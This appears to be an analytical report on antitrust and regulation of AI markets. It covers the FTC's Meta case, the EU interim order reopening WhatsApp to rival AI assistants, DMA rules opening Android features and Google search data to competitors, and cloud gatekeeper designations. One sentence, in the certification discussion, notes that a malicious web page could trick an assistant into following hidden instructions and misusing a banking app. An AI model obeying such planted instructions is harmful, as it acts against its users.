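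This evidence shows convincingly that the apps compete for people's time, and so for advertising. It is weaker evidence that they compete for people who want to share photographs with relatives, because TikTok is a poor replacement for that. The FTC could argue that Meta still dominates this kind of sharing, even though people now spend little of their day on it. But friends' posts had become such a small part of Meta's own apps that it was difficult to treat them as the whole market.

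The FTC appealed in January 2026. If it wins, it will still have to persuade a court to separate businesses that Meta has operated together for more than a decade. Authorities reviewing new AI deals, by contrast, have to judge a start-up before anyone knows whether it would have become a serious rival.

### Which year's market counts

Mehta and Boasberg judged monopoly power at different points. The evidence against Google came from a market without chatbots, and Mehta took chatbots into account only when he chose the remedy. Boasberg had to consider TikTok before he could find any violation. Google would probably have lost under Boasberg's approach too, because Mehta found in 2025 that chatbots had not removed the need for search engines. TikTok was a much closer substitute for what Instagram had become than chatbots were for search engines.

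Looking at the present market makes sense when the government wants a break-up, because a break-up can only help future users, and they gain less if a strong competitor has already arrived. But a company could then buy a rival unlawfully, profit from its absence for years, and keep the business because another competitor eventually caught up. The FTC could not collect money for those years either, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that the provision it had used does not allow this.

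A suit over frontier models would be especially exposed to this problem. A developer with the best model in the year of the complaint may well have lost its lead by the trial, and its lawyers could then easily argue that it has no monopoly. A case about default positions or computing capacity would be more likely to still fit the market when a judge decided it. Continuing practices are also easier to present as a current violation than old purchases, such as those Meta made in 2012 and 2014. The FTC's 2023 suit against Amazon, which has yet to go to trial, concerns continuing practices.

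## The emergency order on AI assistants in WhatsApp

On 9 June 2026 the European Commission ordered Meta to let rival AI assistants use WhatsApp free of charge while it investigated whether Meta had broken the law by banning them. The order came 237 days after Meta announced the ban. In the Google Shopping case, the Commission ordered a change nearly seven years after opening its investigation. It moved faster against Meta by using interim measures, which it can impose on provisional evidence. The Commission has had this power for decades, but before the Meta order it had used it only once since the current rules took effect in 2004.

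### The legal test

The Commission's power to issue emergency orders comes from Article 8 of Regulation 1/2003, the law on how it enforces EU competition rules. The evidence so far must point to an infringement, and there must be an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition. Harm to a single competitor is not enough, since a start-up can go bankrupt without much effect on competition if plenty of others remain. The Commission acts on its own initiative, so a rival can ask for an order but has no right to one. Every order must have a time limit, which the Commission can extend.

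An EU court recognised the Commission's power to issue emergency orders in 1980, long before the regulation put it in writing. In 2001 the Commission used it against IMS Health, a company that sold data on medicine sales. Steptoe says the court suspended that order within a few months because it had serious doubts about the Commission's legal reasoning and did not think the harm was irreparable. The Commission eventually withdrew the order.

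The procedure discouraged officials from using the power. According to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, the Commission follows largely the same steps for an emergency order as in a full case. An emergency order therefore takes much of the work of an ordinary decision, and the Commission runs a higher risk of losing in court. *WhatsApp as a Stress Test for Interim Measures in EU’s Competition Law* (Kirkwood, 2026) cites a review for the Commission in which a case manager and a practising lawyer were among those who called the standard for harm excessively burdensome.

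The Commission had used interim measures under the regulation only once before, in October 2019, against the chipmaker Broadcom. (Its press release on Meta misprints the year as 2009.) It ordered Broadcom to stop applying exclusivity clauses in its contracts with six major customers. The case ended about a year after it formally opened, when Broadcom promised to suspend such clauses for seven years, according to PPC Land. Steptoe notes that the Broadcom decision extended interim measures to harm that builds up gradually. This helps in AI markets, where nobody can say exactly when users will have settled on one assistant.

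### From the ban to the order

Companies connect their systems to WhatsApp through an interface called the WhatsApp Business API. An airline can use it to answer passengers' questions. Until October 2025, an AI developer could also use it to offer a general assistant that people messaged like any other contact. OpenAI reported that 50 million people used ChatGPT this way.

Meta's new WhatsApp terms of 15 October 2025 banned assistants whose main function was AI itself, but still allowed customer-service bots. The ban applied immediately to new providers and from 15 January 2026 to existing ones. After that, Meta AI was the only general assistant left on WhatsApp. Foo's *Meta ordered by EU to allow rival AI chatbots back on WhatsApp* names two of the three companies that complained to the Commission: the Californian developer of the assistant Poke and the French start-up Agentik. The third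 was a Spanish company.

| Date | Event | Days since the ban |
|---|---|---|
| 15 October 2025 | Meta announces the ban | 0 |
| 4 December 2025 | Commission opens an investigation | 50 |
| 15 January 2026 | Ban reaches existing providers | 92 |
| 9 February 2026 | First charge sheet | 117 |
| 4 March 2026 | Meta offers access for a fee | 140 |
| 15 April 2026 | Second charge sheet | 182 |
| 13 May 2026 | Meta stops charging in Europe | 210 |
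| 9 June 2026 | Interim order | 237 |

The Commission took 50 days to decide whether to investigate, 67 more to issue its first statement of objections (the charge sheet), another 65 to issue the second and 55 to issue the final order. Meta then had five working days to comply, until 16 June, 244 days after the ban.

The Commission spent part of this time responding to changes in Meta's policy. Meta answered the first set of objections on 2 March and two days later replaced the ban with a fee. The Commission then had to assess the fee and send Meta a new set of objections. The March offer would have lasted only twelve months, according to Digital Watch's *EU competition scrutiny pushes Meta to reopen WhatsApp AI access* (2026). In May Meta offered a month of free access, according to Hancock's *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots* (2026). Rivals could already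 use WhatsApp without paying when the order came, so its immediate effect was to stop Meta from bringing back the fee or the ban.

### The Commission's case

The European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) provisionally finds that Meta has dominated consumer messaging in the European Economic Area since at least January 2023. Meta then shut competing assistants out of an interface it had built for other companies, which the assistants had previously been able to use. The Commission feared that this would damage competition while small companies and newcomers could still challenge the large ones. An assistant that loses access to WhatsApp loses users and data it could have used to improve, while Meta AI stands to gain both. Some rivals might close before a final ruling.

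The legal category is refusal to supply, and the law on it depends heavily on whether the company ever granted access. In *Bronner* (1998), the EU's top court ruled that a dominant company refusing access for the first time generally breaks the law only if competitors cannot do without that access. Steptoe explains that an authority can prove an abuse more easily when the company withdraws access it had already given.

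A recent ruling on Google may help the Commission further. Italy's competition authority had penalised Google for keeping the energy company Enel's app for finding and booking charging stations off Android Auto, its platform for cars. The dispute reached the EU's top court (Clifford Chance, 2025). In a paper summarised by PYMNTS, the legal scholar Pablo Ibáñez Colomo argues that the court's reasoning would have removed the need to prove indispensability even in *Bronner*. Steptoe still expects the main case against Meta to depend on whether assistants need WhatsApp. That seems too pessimistic about the Commission's chances if the courts accept that Meta built the interface for outsiders. Meta could answer that it built the interface for shops and airlines to talk to their customers, and never intended it for rival assistants.

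The Commission published the full decision on 20 October 2026. According to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, the Commission rejected three defences: that assistants did not need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified excluding them, and that the fee had restored meaningful access. Meta had attributed the technical pressures to the volume of messages that chatbots generate. Its offer in March to carry those messages for a fee weakened this argument.

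### Why the fee counted as a ban

TechBriefly's *Meta reverses AI ban on WhatsApp to avoid EU antitrust fine* (2026) gives the European fee as €0.0490 to €0.1323 per message, depending on the country. A developer whose assistant split an answer into three messages paid three times. A user who received ten messages a day would have cost the developer between €14.70 and €39.69 over thirty days, not counting the cost of running the model. Few companies could afford that for users who pay nothing. Teresa Ribera, the commissioner in charge of competition, called the fee "not economically sustainable for competitors" in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026).

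Meta's later prices support her view. Meta (2026) puts the price of a typical reply from its own AI agent for businesses at 4 to 5 US cents, including AI processing and delivery. It had charged rival assistants in Europe roughly 6 to 16 cents for delivery alone. The two products have different customers, but it is hard to see the rivals' fee as a contribution to the cost of carrying messages.

Restoring the old terms gave the Commission a standard it could apply within days. Letting Meta charge a lower price would have required someone to decide what was reasonable, and that question took eight years to settle in the Microsoft server case. *Poke available again on WhatsApp in Europe after EU action* (Ferrari and Crofts, 2026) reports that Poke's developer was open to "reasonable" charges and preferred to pay per user. The Commission may still have to address price in its final decision.

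### The assistants that returned

Meta's *New pricing policy for AI Providers leveraging the WhatsApp Business Platform* (2026), last updated in October, confirms that developers have not paid for replies to users in the European Economic Area since 13 May. Poke announced its return to WhatsApp two days after the order. The Decoder's *ChatGPT returns to WhatsApp in Europe* reports that ChatGPT came back on 13 July, but only in Europe. It had been away for almost six months.

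Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT is back on WhatsApp, the EU forced Meta to do it* says that some users got access to ChatGPT before others, and that a few reported losing their WhatsApp accounts after it messaged them. Nobody has confirmed the cause, which may have been an automatic spam filter. Meta still permits general assistants only in countries where the law obliges it to.

Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August 2026, according to Slaughter and May, the law firm representing it. The order binds Meta while the appeal is pending. If Meta disobeys, the Commission can impose a fine or daily penalties.

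The order lasts until the Commission decides the main case, or until June 2029 at the latest, and the case may take longer than that. Kirkwood cites a finding that the Commission's investigations into possible infringements take almost four years on average. At that pace, a case opened in December 2025 would end in late 2029. Ribera said she hoped to finish before the order expired. Otherwise, the Commission would have to renew it or let Meta close the interface again shortly before the ruling.

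### Faster orders in Italy and Brazil

| Authority | Date of order | Days since the ban | What assistants pay to reply to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 24 December 2025 | 70 | A fee from 16 February 2026, nothing since 13 May |
| Brazil | 12 January 2026 | 89 | A fee since 11 March 2026 |
| Turkey | 14 May 2026 | 211 | Nothing since 15 October 2026 |
| European Commission | 9 June 2026 | 237 | A fee from 11 March 2026, nothing since 13 May |

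Italy's authority was already investigating how Meta had added Meta AI to WhatsApp. It extended that case to the new terms in November 2025 and gave Meta a week to respond to the proposed measures, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures*. Its order came 22 days before the ban was due to force ChatGPT and other existing providers off WhatsApp, whereas the Commission was restoring access they had already lost.

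Meta responded by charging for access. From 16 February, developers in Italy paid about €0.0572 for each reply from their assistants, according to Digital Watch's *Italy becomes test case for WhatsApp AI chatbot monetisation*. The Italian order had stopped the ban but had not settled what Meta could charge, and Meta did much the same across Europe a few weeks later. The Commission had first left Italy out of its case to avoid duplication, but added it in April when it challenged the fee. The Commission's slower order was more useful to developers because it specified free access.

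Brazil's competition authority, CADE, issued an order against Meta on 12 January 2026 and threatened it with a fine of 250,000 reais a day. Norton Rose Fulbright reports that a federal court suspended the order soon afterwards at Meta's request. But since 11 March, Meta has listed Brazil among the countries where it is legally required to admit rival assistants, although it still charges them there. The suspension therefore cannot have ended the matter.

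The Turkish Competition Authority's *It was Decided to Initiate an Investigation and Impose an Interim Measure* (2026) announced a similar order on 5 June, three weeks after the authority's board adopted it. Meta did not list Turkey as open to rivals until mid-October, so rivals may not benefit from an order until months after it is adopted.

National authorities in the EU can move faster than the Commission because they face lower legal thresholds and fewer procedural steps. In February 2026 Norton Rose Fulbright expected the Commission to propose a revision of Regulation 1/2003 later in the year. The firm thought the revision might shorten the procedure, for example by dropping the oral hearing in very urgent cases, but would probably not make irreparable harm much easier to prove. The procedure seems the right part to change, because it took up most of the 187 days between the opening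 of the Meta case and the order, and a weaker test of harm would make mistaken orders more likely.

### The American standard

The American agencies need a judge's approval for an order of this kind. Under a 2008 Supreme Court ruling, anyone seeking a preliminary injunction must normally show that they will probably win the case, that they will probably suffer irreparable harm without the injunction, that the balance of hardship favours them, and that the order would serve the public interest. The Federal Trade Commission faces a slightly easier test, which weighs its chance of winning against the other interests involved and does not require separate proof of irreparable harm.

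The larger obstacle is that American courts rarely make a company deal with its competitors. In 2021 Judge Boasberg held that Facebook's general policy of denying rival apps access to its programming interfaces was not unlawful in itself. A complaint about WhatsApp would have to overcome that reasoning before a judge considered urgency. Such orders can also be overturned quickly. An appeals court reversed the December 1997 injunction against Microsoft six months after it was issued.

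### The cost of a mistaken order

If Meta eventually wins, it will have carried its competitors' messages for up to three years without payment. American courts usually require a private plaintiff to put up money to cover the defendant's losses if an injunction turns out to be wrong, but Article 8 has no such requirement. However, the order did not make Meta build anything or hand over any technology, and Ribera stressed that Meta only had to resume what it had been doing until January. The possible loss is limited for a company of Meta's size, while a start-up that closes during the investigation will not reopen even if Meta loses.

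A mistaken order could do more damage by discouraging other companies from opening their interfaces. If opening an interface voluntarily makes it legally harder to close, a cautious company may never open it. The law's leniency towards first refusals strengthens the incentive to keep it closed. Companies usually open interfaces because they profit from them, as Meta does from business messages, so the effect is probably modest for established products. It could be larger for new AI services whose owners do not yet know which uses they will want to allow.

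Meta publicly objected to the order on price, calling it "regulatory overreach subsidized by the many European companies that pay" (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). In June this argument was weak. Businesses paid to send marketing messages, but the assistants sent ordinary replies to users, which Meta had not charged any business for since November 2024.

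The objection became stronger on 1 October 2026, when Meta began charging businesses for replies as well. A European shop now pays when its staff answer a customer on WhatsApp, while OpenAI pays nothing when ChatGPT does the same. The Commission could reasonably let Meta charge assistants the ordinary business rate. That rate would still be expensive for a free chatbot that sends each user dozens of messages, but it would be much harder to describe as a way of excluding rivals.

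### Whether frontier developers need WhatsApp

Meta has said the Commission "incorrectly assumes" that the interface is a key way for chatbots to reach people. Meta has a point about the largest developers. The 50 million people using ChatGPT through WhatsApp were a small part of its audience, which had reached about 800 million a week by October 2025. When the ban took effect, OpenAI directed users to its own apps and website and let them link their accounts to keep their chats. After Meta dropped the European fee, OpenAI waited two months to return, although it may have wanted the certainty of the June order first.

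Access matters more to small assistants. Poke works through messaging apps, so losing WhatsApp, one of the most popular in Europe, removes much of its potential market, and its developer returned almost immediately. Ribera was also thinking of companies this size when she mentioned Europe's 6,700 AI start-ups. But small assistants usually run on models trained by larger developers, so keeping them in business does not add another company that can train a frontier model. It does give users more choice and make it harder for Meta to move its messaging users to its own AI.

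Even for small assistants, the order only restores the position they had before. Meta AI is built into WhatsApp's screens, while a user has to find ChatGPT's number and start a conversation with it. The order does not address this difference. Italy's authority had proposed also forbidding Meta to change WhatsApp in ways that would give Meta AI more prominence at its rivals' expense.

### Why interim measures cannot create a position

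The Commission imposes interim measures before it has proved an infringement, so it needs a way to protect competition without deciding the case in advance. Restoring the situation before the disputed conduct does this well. The old terms are known, the company has shown it can operate under them, and it can return to its new policy if it wins. Newcomers can benefit too, because any assistant launched in Europe today can use the reopened interface.

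An order to create new access would lack these advantages. If Meta had never let outside assistants into WhatsApp, the Commission would have had to design the access, set its price and defend a harder legal claim, all on provisional evidence. For phones, it has used the Digital Markets Act, rather than an emergency order, to require new forms of access. Steptoe points out that none of that law's duties properly fitted the WhatsApp ban.

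The same limit would apply further up the AI industry. Interim measures could help a developer if a dominant supplier of chips or computing power suddenly cut it off to favour the supplier's own models. They would do little for a developer that had never been able to get enough computing power, because the authority would have no earlier supply to restore.

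## The Digital Markets Act and Google's AI assistant

On 16 July 2026 the European Commission specified how Google must open Android phones to rival AI assistants and share search data with competitors, including AI chatbots. It acted under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which sets rules in advance for the largest digital platforms. Google has been subject to both duties since March 2024. Competitors should get access to the search data from January 2027 and to most of the Android features by August 2027.

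### How the Act works

The European Commission designates a company as a gatekeeper for particular "core platform services", such as a search engine, a browser or an operating system. Its *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026) gives the thresholds. The company must have had EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last year. Its service must also have had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in each of those three years. A company that meets the thresholds can argue that its service is not an important gateway, and the Commission can designate a smaller service after an investigation. The Commission does not have to define a market first, which is the step where the American case against Meta failed.

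The duties apply six months after designation. Some are simple prohibitions, such as the ban on gatekeepers ranking their own services above rivals'. Others require engineering work, and the gatekeeper first proposes how to comply. The Commission then discusses the proposal with the gatekeeper and the companies meant to benefit, a process it calls regulatory dialogue.

If the talks do not settle how a duty should work in practice, the Commission can open specification proceedings. It publishes draft measures for comment and has six months to adopt a binding decision. A gatekeeper can also ask for such a decision. None had done so by April 2026, although several had complained that the rules were unclear.

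Specification proceedings cannot end in a fine. To impose one, the Commission has to open a non-compliance case, which it may do if a gatekeeper disregards a specification decision. Fines can reach 10% of the gatekeeper's worldwide annual turnover, or 20% for a repeated breach. The Commission aims to finish non-compliance cases within a year, but the deadline is not binding.

### What rival assistants gain on Android

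About 60% of European mobile users have an Android phone, and Gemini, Google's assistant, can do things on it that a rival's app cannot. In *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe*, the economist Fiona Scott Morton (2026) argues that this could tip the market toward Gemini. Most people carry one phone, so an assistant that works badly on it has no other good way to reach them. Its developer also loses interactions it could learn from.

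The Android part of the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* lists eleven features that Google must open.

| Group | Feature | What a rival assistant will be able to do | Can Google require certification? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invocation | Long press on the home button | Open over the current screen and use what is on it | No |
| Invocation | Wake word | Start by voice, even with the display off | No |
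| Context | App data stored on the phone | Search it in one place | Yes |
| Context | Context-aware intelligence | Offer help unprompted, based on the screen or location | Yes |
| Context | Ambient data | Receive live input from the microphone, camera and screen | No |
| Action | Structured integration with apps | Send a message or schedule a meeting in another app | Yes |
| Action | Screen automation | Operate another app in the background | Yes |
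| Action | System integration | Change settings such as brightness | Yes |
| Resources | Models already on the phone | Use them on the same terms as Google's services | No |
| Resources | The rival's own models | Run them with equal access to the hardware | No |
| Resources | Background execution | Keep working while the user does something else | No |

Some of the present gaps come from the way Google built Android. The phrase "Hey Google" works because a dedicated chip listens all the time, and Google has kept that chip closed to other developers. It must now let them register their own wake words. Android also gives central access to stored app data only to the default assistant, and there can be only one. Under the decision, an assistant no longer has to be the default to get that access, so someone could keep Gemini as the default and still let ChatGPT find a flight number in their email.

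The models in the table are small and run on the phone instead of in a data centre. They answer quickly, work offline and keep data on the device, but they are much weaker than frontier models. A rival can use the small models already installed, including Google's Gemini Nano, or add its own.

Google must provide all this for free on Android phones from every manufacturer, and users decide which assistants get access. For example, a user could choose ChatGPT as the preferred assistant and call it by voice (Sood, 2026, *Google is pushing back against opening up Android AI and Search*). Most of the changes must arrive with Android 18, by 1 August 2027. The ability to respond to several assistants' wake words at once must arrive with Android 19, by 1 August 2028. Whenever Google adds a function to one of these features for its own services, it must also give it to rivals.

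Official texts list eleven features, while Wolters Kluwer's legal commentary *Keeping the Gate* (2026) lists twelve. The Commission's draft of April 2026 had thirteen. Rivals keep proactive suggestions, but the final version includes them in context-aware intelligence instead of listing them separately, which leaves twelve features. The Commission gets eleven by counting access to Google's own apps, such as Gmail and Maps, as part of structured integration.

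Scott Morton expected the measures to prevent a monopoly in AI services if the Commission enforced them as drafted. Her prediction seems too confident, because phone makers can still preinstall an assistant, make it the default and charge its developer for that placement. So Gemini can remain the first assistant most Android users see, and experiments on search defaults suggest that many of them will never try another. Her paper also predates the final decision, which is later and looser than the draft.

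### Google's power to certify its rivals

Google may restrict five of the features to assistants that meet privacy, security and integrity standards. It must publish draft terms by 1 February 2027 and final terms by 1 May 2027, and accept applications from that day. Each assessment can take at most four weeks. Independent certifiers can also approve an assistant. Google may not add commercial conditions.

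Wolters Kluwer objects that these five features are almost exactly the ones a rival needs most, because they let an assistant understand what the user is doing and act on it. The criteria are also vague. For example, an assistant must have "advanced reasoning capabilities" and be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks". Google turns these phrases into detailed tests, approves the independent certifiers, appoints the body that hears appeals and can temporarily suspend a certified assistant that it believes is causing serious harm. The Commission wrote in its 2025 decision on Apple that the choice of beneficiaries "cannot be left to the discretion of the gatekeeper".

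The Commission has a reasonable case for a security check. The Apple decision covered devices such as headphones and watches, whereas an assistant that can operate a banking app could do serious damage if a malicious web page tricked it into following hidden instructions. But this risk does not explain why Google, which competes with every applicant, should run the check. The four-week limit prevents Google from stalling an application, but a rival that fails still has to appeal to a body that Google appointed.

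The final decision also makes Google harder to supervise. The draft would have put public versions of all Google's progress reports online, including monthly ones. Now only the final report on each feature automatically requires a public version. In several places the Commission replaced a duty to provide a particular programming interface with a duty to achieve a result. Outside developers can test an interface themselves, but officials may have to judge whether Google has achieved a result. The looser wording does have one advantage in a fast-moving field, which is that Google cannot escape the duty by rebuilding a feature differently.

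### Search data for competitors and chatbots

The second decision concerns data on what people type into Google and what they click on, much the same data as in the American search order. Google has had more than 90% of the European search market for decades, so no competitor can collect as much of this data.

The search part of the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* explains why Google's first offer of search data had no meaningful uptake. Google removed between 90 and 100% of unique queries from the data and excluded AI chatbots. A small search engine most needs unusual queries to learn from, because it already sees plenty of common ones.

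Google must now share users' queries, their language and device type, the results they saw, the position of each result, and how they interacted with the results. It does not have to share its algorithms, and it removes the web addresses of advertisements from the data. Rijo (2026), in *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries*, reports that competitors will get daily records that include the searcher's region. The data will be at least a week old. Each competitor can receive it for up to five years, a limit that should encourage competitors to develop their own technology.

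Before sharing anything, Google has to make the data anonymous in three main steps:

1. It removes usernames, internet addresses, exact times and other details that could link several searches to one person.
2. It deletes very long queries and those with rare terms, such as full names, passwords or street addresses.
3. It generalises or deletes further details until every user belongs to a group of at least 1,000 people with the same location, device type and language. For 95% of users, the group will have at least 29,000 members.

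Recipients must also keep the data in a separate system and must not combine it with other data or try to identify anyone. An independent auditor checks their safeguards before they get access, again within six months and then every year.

Google appealed to the EU's General Court in September 2026. *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes Google's objection to sharing "people's private search history without sufficient anonymization". This objection has some force, because the Commission relies on contracts and audits to reduce the remaining risk to an insignificant level, and a contract would not bind someone who stole the data. But the rules remove much of what would make a stolen copy dangerous, and they limit access to companies that pass the audit. Google has asked the court to suspend the order during the appeal, according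 to *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (The News International, 2026). Google is also challenging the Android decision, arguing that Android is already open to other services, according to *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (Euronews, 2026).

The price covers the extra cost of preparing, storing and sending the data, plus a return on the capital this requires, capped at Google's average cost of capital. Google can charge an additional margin only in exceptional cases, for instance to a very large search engine, and never to small or medium-sized firms. The Commission has fixed this formula in advance, which should prevent a repeat of the long dispute over price in the Microsoft server case.

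Recipients share the recurring common costs equally. If these came to €6 million a year, six recipients would pay €1 million each, but if there were only two, each would pay €3 million. A small search engine would pay the same share as OpenAI, so the price could still deter some of the companies that need the data most.

Chatbots qualify if they offer online search. The Act gives the right to search engines, and a chatbot that searches the web needs to find good pages to write a reliable answer. The Commission also wants to stop Google's advantage in search from carrying over to its own chatbots. An applicant needs at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU. It must have offered search there for two years, or be less than two years old and have raised more than €50 million. On this wording, Anthropic would have to wait until sometime in 2027, because it was founded in 2021 and added web search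 to its assistant Claude only in 2025.

Recipients may not train general-purpose AI models on the data. The data can help a chatbot find better pages, but it will not help a developer bring the underlying model up to the frontier. Google had to finish the dataset by November 2026 and has to settle the price by January 2027, when sharing starts.

### How much time the Act saves

The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) confirms that Google has had to comply with both duties since 7 March 2024. Competitors should therefore get search data about two years and ten months late. The delay is nearly three years and five months for most of the Android features, and a year longer for simultaneous wake words.

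Most of this time went on talks with Google before the formal procedure began. The Commission opened both proceedings on 27 January 2026 and decided them in 170 days, slightly less than it took to issue the emergency order on WhatsApp. The Commission says it concluded from two years of talks that a specification decision was the fastest route, but it could have opened the proceedings in 2024, when companies were already showing little interest in Google's dataset.

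An ordinary competition case can take twice as long, as Google Shopping did. But the earlier Android case changed Google's conduct after three and a half years, about as long as rivals will have waited for most of the Android features under the DMA. The comparison is a little unfair to the Act because some of these features are newer than the duty. Google launched Magic Cue, which makes proactive suggestions, only in August 2025. Even so, the Act has so far saved less time than one might expect from a law that removes the need to prove dominance and abuse.

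The larger time saving may come later, because once Google has opened a feature, it has to share improvements to it without a new case. This matters for AI assistants because an order limited to their 2026 functions could be out of date before it took effect.

### The first two years of enforcement

In April 2026 the European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) counted seven gatekeepers with 23 services: Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft. The Commission had opened four specification proceedings. It had finished the two against Apple in March 2025 and would finish the two against Google that July. It had also opened seven non-compliance cases. (The staff paper counts six, leaving out the newest.)

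| Company | Subject | Opened | Position in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | Telling users about offers outside its App Store | March 2024 | €500 million fine, April 2025 |
| Meta | Consent to combining personal data | March 2024 | €200 million fine, April 2025 |
| Apple | Browser choice and default settings | March 2024 | Closed after changes, April 2025 |
| Google | Favouring its own services in search | March 2024 | Open |
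| Google | Telling users about offers outside Google Play | March 2024 | Open |
| Apple | Conditions for rival app stores | June 2024 | Open |
| Google | Demoting news publishers in search | November 2025 | Open |

The three finished cases took thirteen months each, far less time than the antitrust cases against the same companies. Two cases against Google had already run for more than two years, including one about the same kind of self-preferencing as Google Shopping. The two fines were each roughly 0.15% of the company's annual turnover, and both companies appealed.

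Meta had offered Facebook and Instagram users a choice between accepting fully personalised advertising and paying a subscription. In December 2025 it announced that it would add a free version with less personalised advertising, according to the European Commission's *Annual report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026).

The clearest evidence for specification decisions also comes from Apple. In March 2025 the Commission ordered the company to open nine iPhone features to other companies' devices, and several were available by December. Google, which was under no such decision, had received 57 public requests for access to Android features by March 2026 and had released no solutions in response. Apple had released solutions for 22 requests and Microsoft for seven. The 57 requests are evidence against the gatekeepers' claim that the Commission overestimates demand for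 interoperability.

Small design changes can matter a great deal. In July 2025, after the Commission challenged Apple's rules for rival app stores, Apple simplified the steps for installing them. Epic Games reported that the share of people who gave up while installing its store then fell from 65% to 25%.

The small browser Aloha reported 250% growth in new users after Apple and Google introduced choice screens, and Mozilla said that Firefox's daily users on iPhones doubled in Germany and France. These are the companies' own figures, and a browser with a tiny share can double its users and still have a small share. The reported growth is therefore compatible with Vasquez Duque's finding that the same choice screens had little effect on Chrome's share.

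Some businesses lost out when Google gave comparison and booking sites more space on its European search pages. Trade associations blame this change for a 20 to 30% drop in web traffic or direct sales at small hotels, and a 40 to 50% drop in some retailers' unpaid search traffic. These claims also come from interested parties, but if they are even partly right, the Act moved some visitors from hotels' own sites to large booking platforms, one of which is itself a gatekeeper.

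The European Commission concluded that the Act is "fit for purpose" and needs no amendment. It was reviewing its own enforcement after only two years, and it did not report how much market shares had changed. It also argues that ordinary competition cases would have taken much longer and cost more. That is plausible for the changes Apple made, but harder to accept for Google's search data, which few, if any, competitors had found worth buying.

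### Delayed products and American pressure

Companies can respond to a duty to share new features by not launching them in Europe. In June 2024, Apple announced that it would hold back its AI features and iPhone screen mirroring on Macs there, and blamed the DMA. European iPhone users got the AI features in spring 2025, about five months after Americans. The July 2026 decision gives Google a similar incentive, because the company must also share with rivals each new Gemini function that falls under one of the eleven features.

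Scott Morton doubts that Apple would want to wait long before selling phones with its new version of Siri to 500 million Europeans. Commercial pressure should limit the delays, and a company that blames the law for a delay has an interest in making the law unpopular. Still, delays harm users, and in AI a few months can mean missing a generation of models. Apple's new Siri also uses Google's Gemini under a partnership announced in January 2026. Scott Morton wants the Commission to examine that deal because the Android decision does not help assistants on iPhones.

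The American government objects to the Act as a whole. In February 2025 the White House threatened tariffs in response to foreign taxes and rules on American technology companies, and named the DMA among the laws it would scrutinise. Six of the seven gatekeepers have American parent companies, and the seventh, ByteDance, is Chinese. The Commission replies that the Act's thresholds are the same wherever a company is based. The tariff threat may still make specification decisions, which carry no fine, more attractive to officials.

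Small European search engines and assistants can use the two Google decisions, but OpenAI, an American company, is among those with the most to gain from both. The decisions are therefore also hard to describe as a transfer from American companies to European ones.

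## Whether cloud providers and AI developers can be designated

Google had to open Android to rival assistants because the Commission had already designated it a gatekeeper under the Digital Markets Act. The Act binds only designated companies, and only for the services that the Commission names. On 8 December 2026 the Commission named the first two cloud services, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure, but it has not yet named an AI assistant. ChatGPT will probably meet the numerical test for search engines in 2028, but a developer that sells its models mainly to other firms may never fit the Act's categories.

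### The list and the thresholds

The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) lists ten kinds of core platform service: online marketplaces and app stores (counted as one kind), search engines, social networks, video-sharing sites, messaging services, operating systems, browsers, virtual assistants, cloud computing and online advertising. AI models are not on the list, but a product built on a model can qualify if it provides one of the ten services.

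A model can also come under the Act as part of a service that the Commission has already designated. The Act's definition of search results covers information in any format, including "a direct answer", so Google's existing duties for search apply to the AI summaries on its results pages. Wolters Kluwer's *Generative AI in Check* notes that the ban on gatekeepers ranking their own services first covers social networks and virtual assistants as well as search engines.

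Each of the Act's numerical thresholds stands for a broader requirement that a gatekeeper has to meet.

| Requirement | Numbers that create the presumption |
|---|---|
| A significant impact on the EU market | EU turnover of €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of €75 billion in the last one, with the same service in at least three member states |
| A service that is an important gateway for businesses to reach users | 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in the last financial year |
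| An entrenched and durable position | Both user numbers in each of the last three financial years |

A company that meets all these thresholds must tell the Commission within two months, and the Commission then has 45 working days to designate it. If a company falls short, the Commission can still investigate whether it meets the three requirements, considering factors such as switching costs, network effects and how many layers of the industry the company owns. The Commission aims to finish such an investigation within twelve months. It used this route for the two cloud services.

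### How AWS and Azure became gatekeepers

The Commission opened its investigations on 18 November 2025, after a series of failures showed how much depends on a few providers. The Next Web's *The EU is about to declare AWS and Azure gatekeepers* reports that a 15-hour AWS outage disrupted Apple and McDonald's, and that the American providers receive roughly 70% of European cloud infrastructure revenue.

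On 25 June 2026 the Commission told Amazon and Microsoft its provisional view. The European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) acknowledges that neither service meets the numerical thresholds, although they are the two largest in the EU. This is probably because of how the Act counts users. For cloud computing, an end user is someone who pays in some form to use the provider's cloud services, and a business user is a firm that offers its own cloud services from the provider's data centres. A traveller who books a flight on a website that runs on AWS is the airline's customer and does not count, and the airline may not count as a business user either. Much of an economy can therefore depend on a cloud service that has few users under the Act's definitions.

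The Commission relied instead on lock-in, high switching costs and the companies' long lead. It also found that their AI tools and partnerships had become "a decisive factor in cloud procurement", and that AWS and Azure kept much of the new demand that AI brought. The final decision confirmed these views. According to the European Commission's *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*, the companies' proprietary technology makes it hard for customers to leave, and their heavy investment in AI strengthens their position.

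The investigations took 385 days, about three weeks longer than the target, and the duties apply from June 2027. The Act let the Commission impose duties on two companies whose shares of the cloud market are probably too small for an ordinary abuse-of-dominance case.

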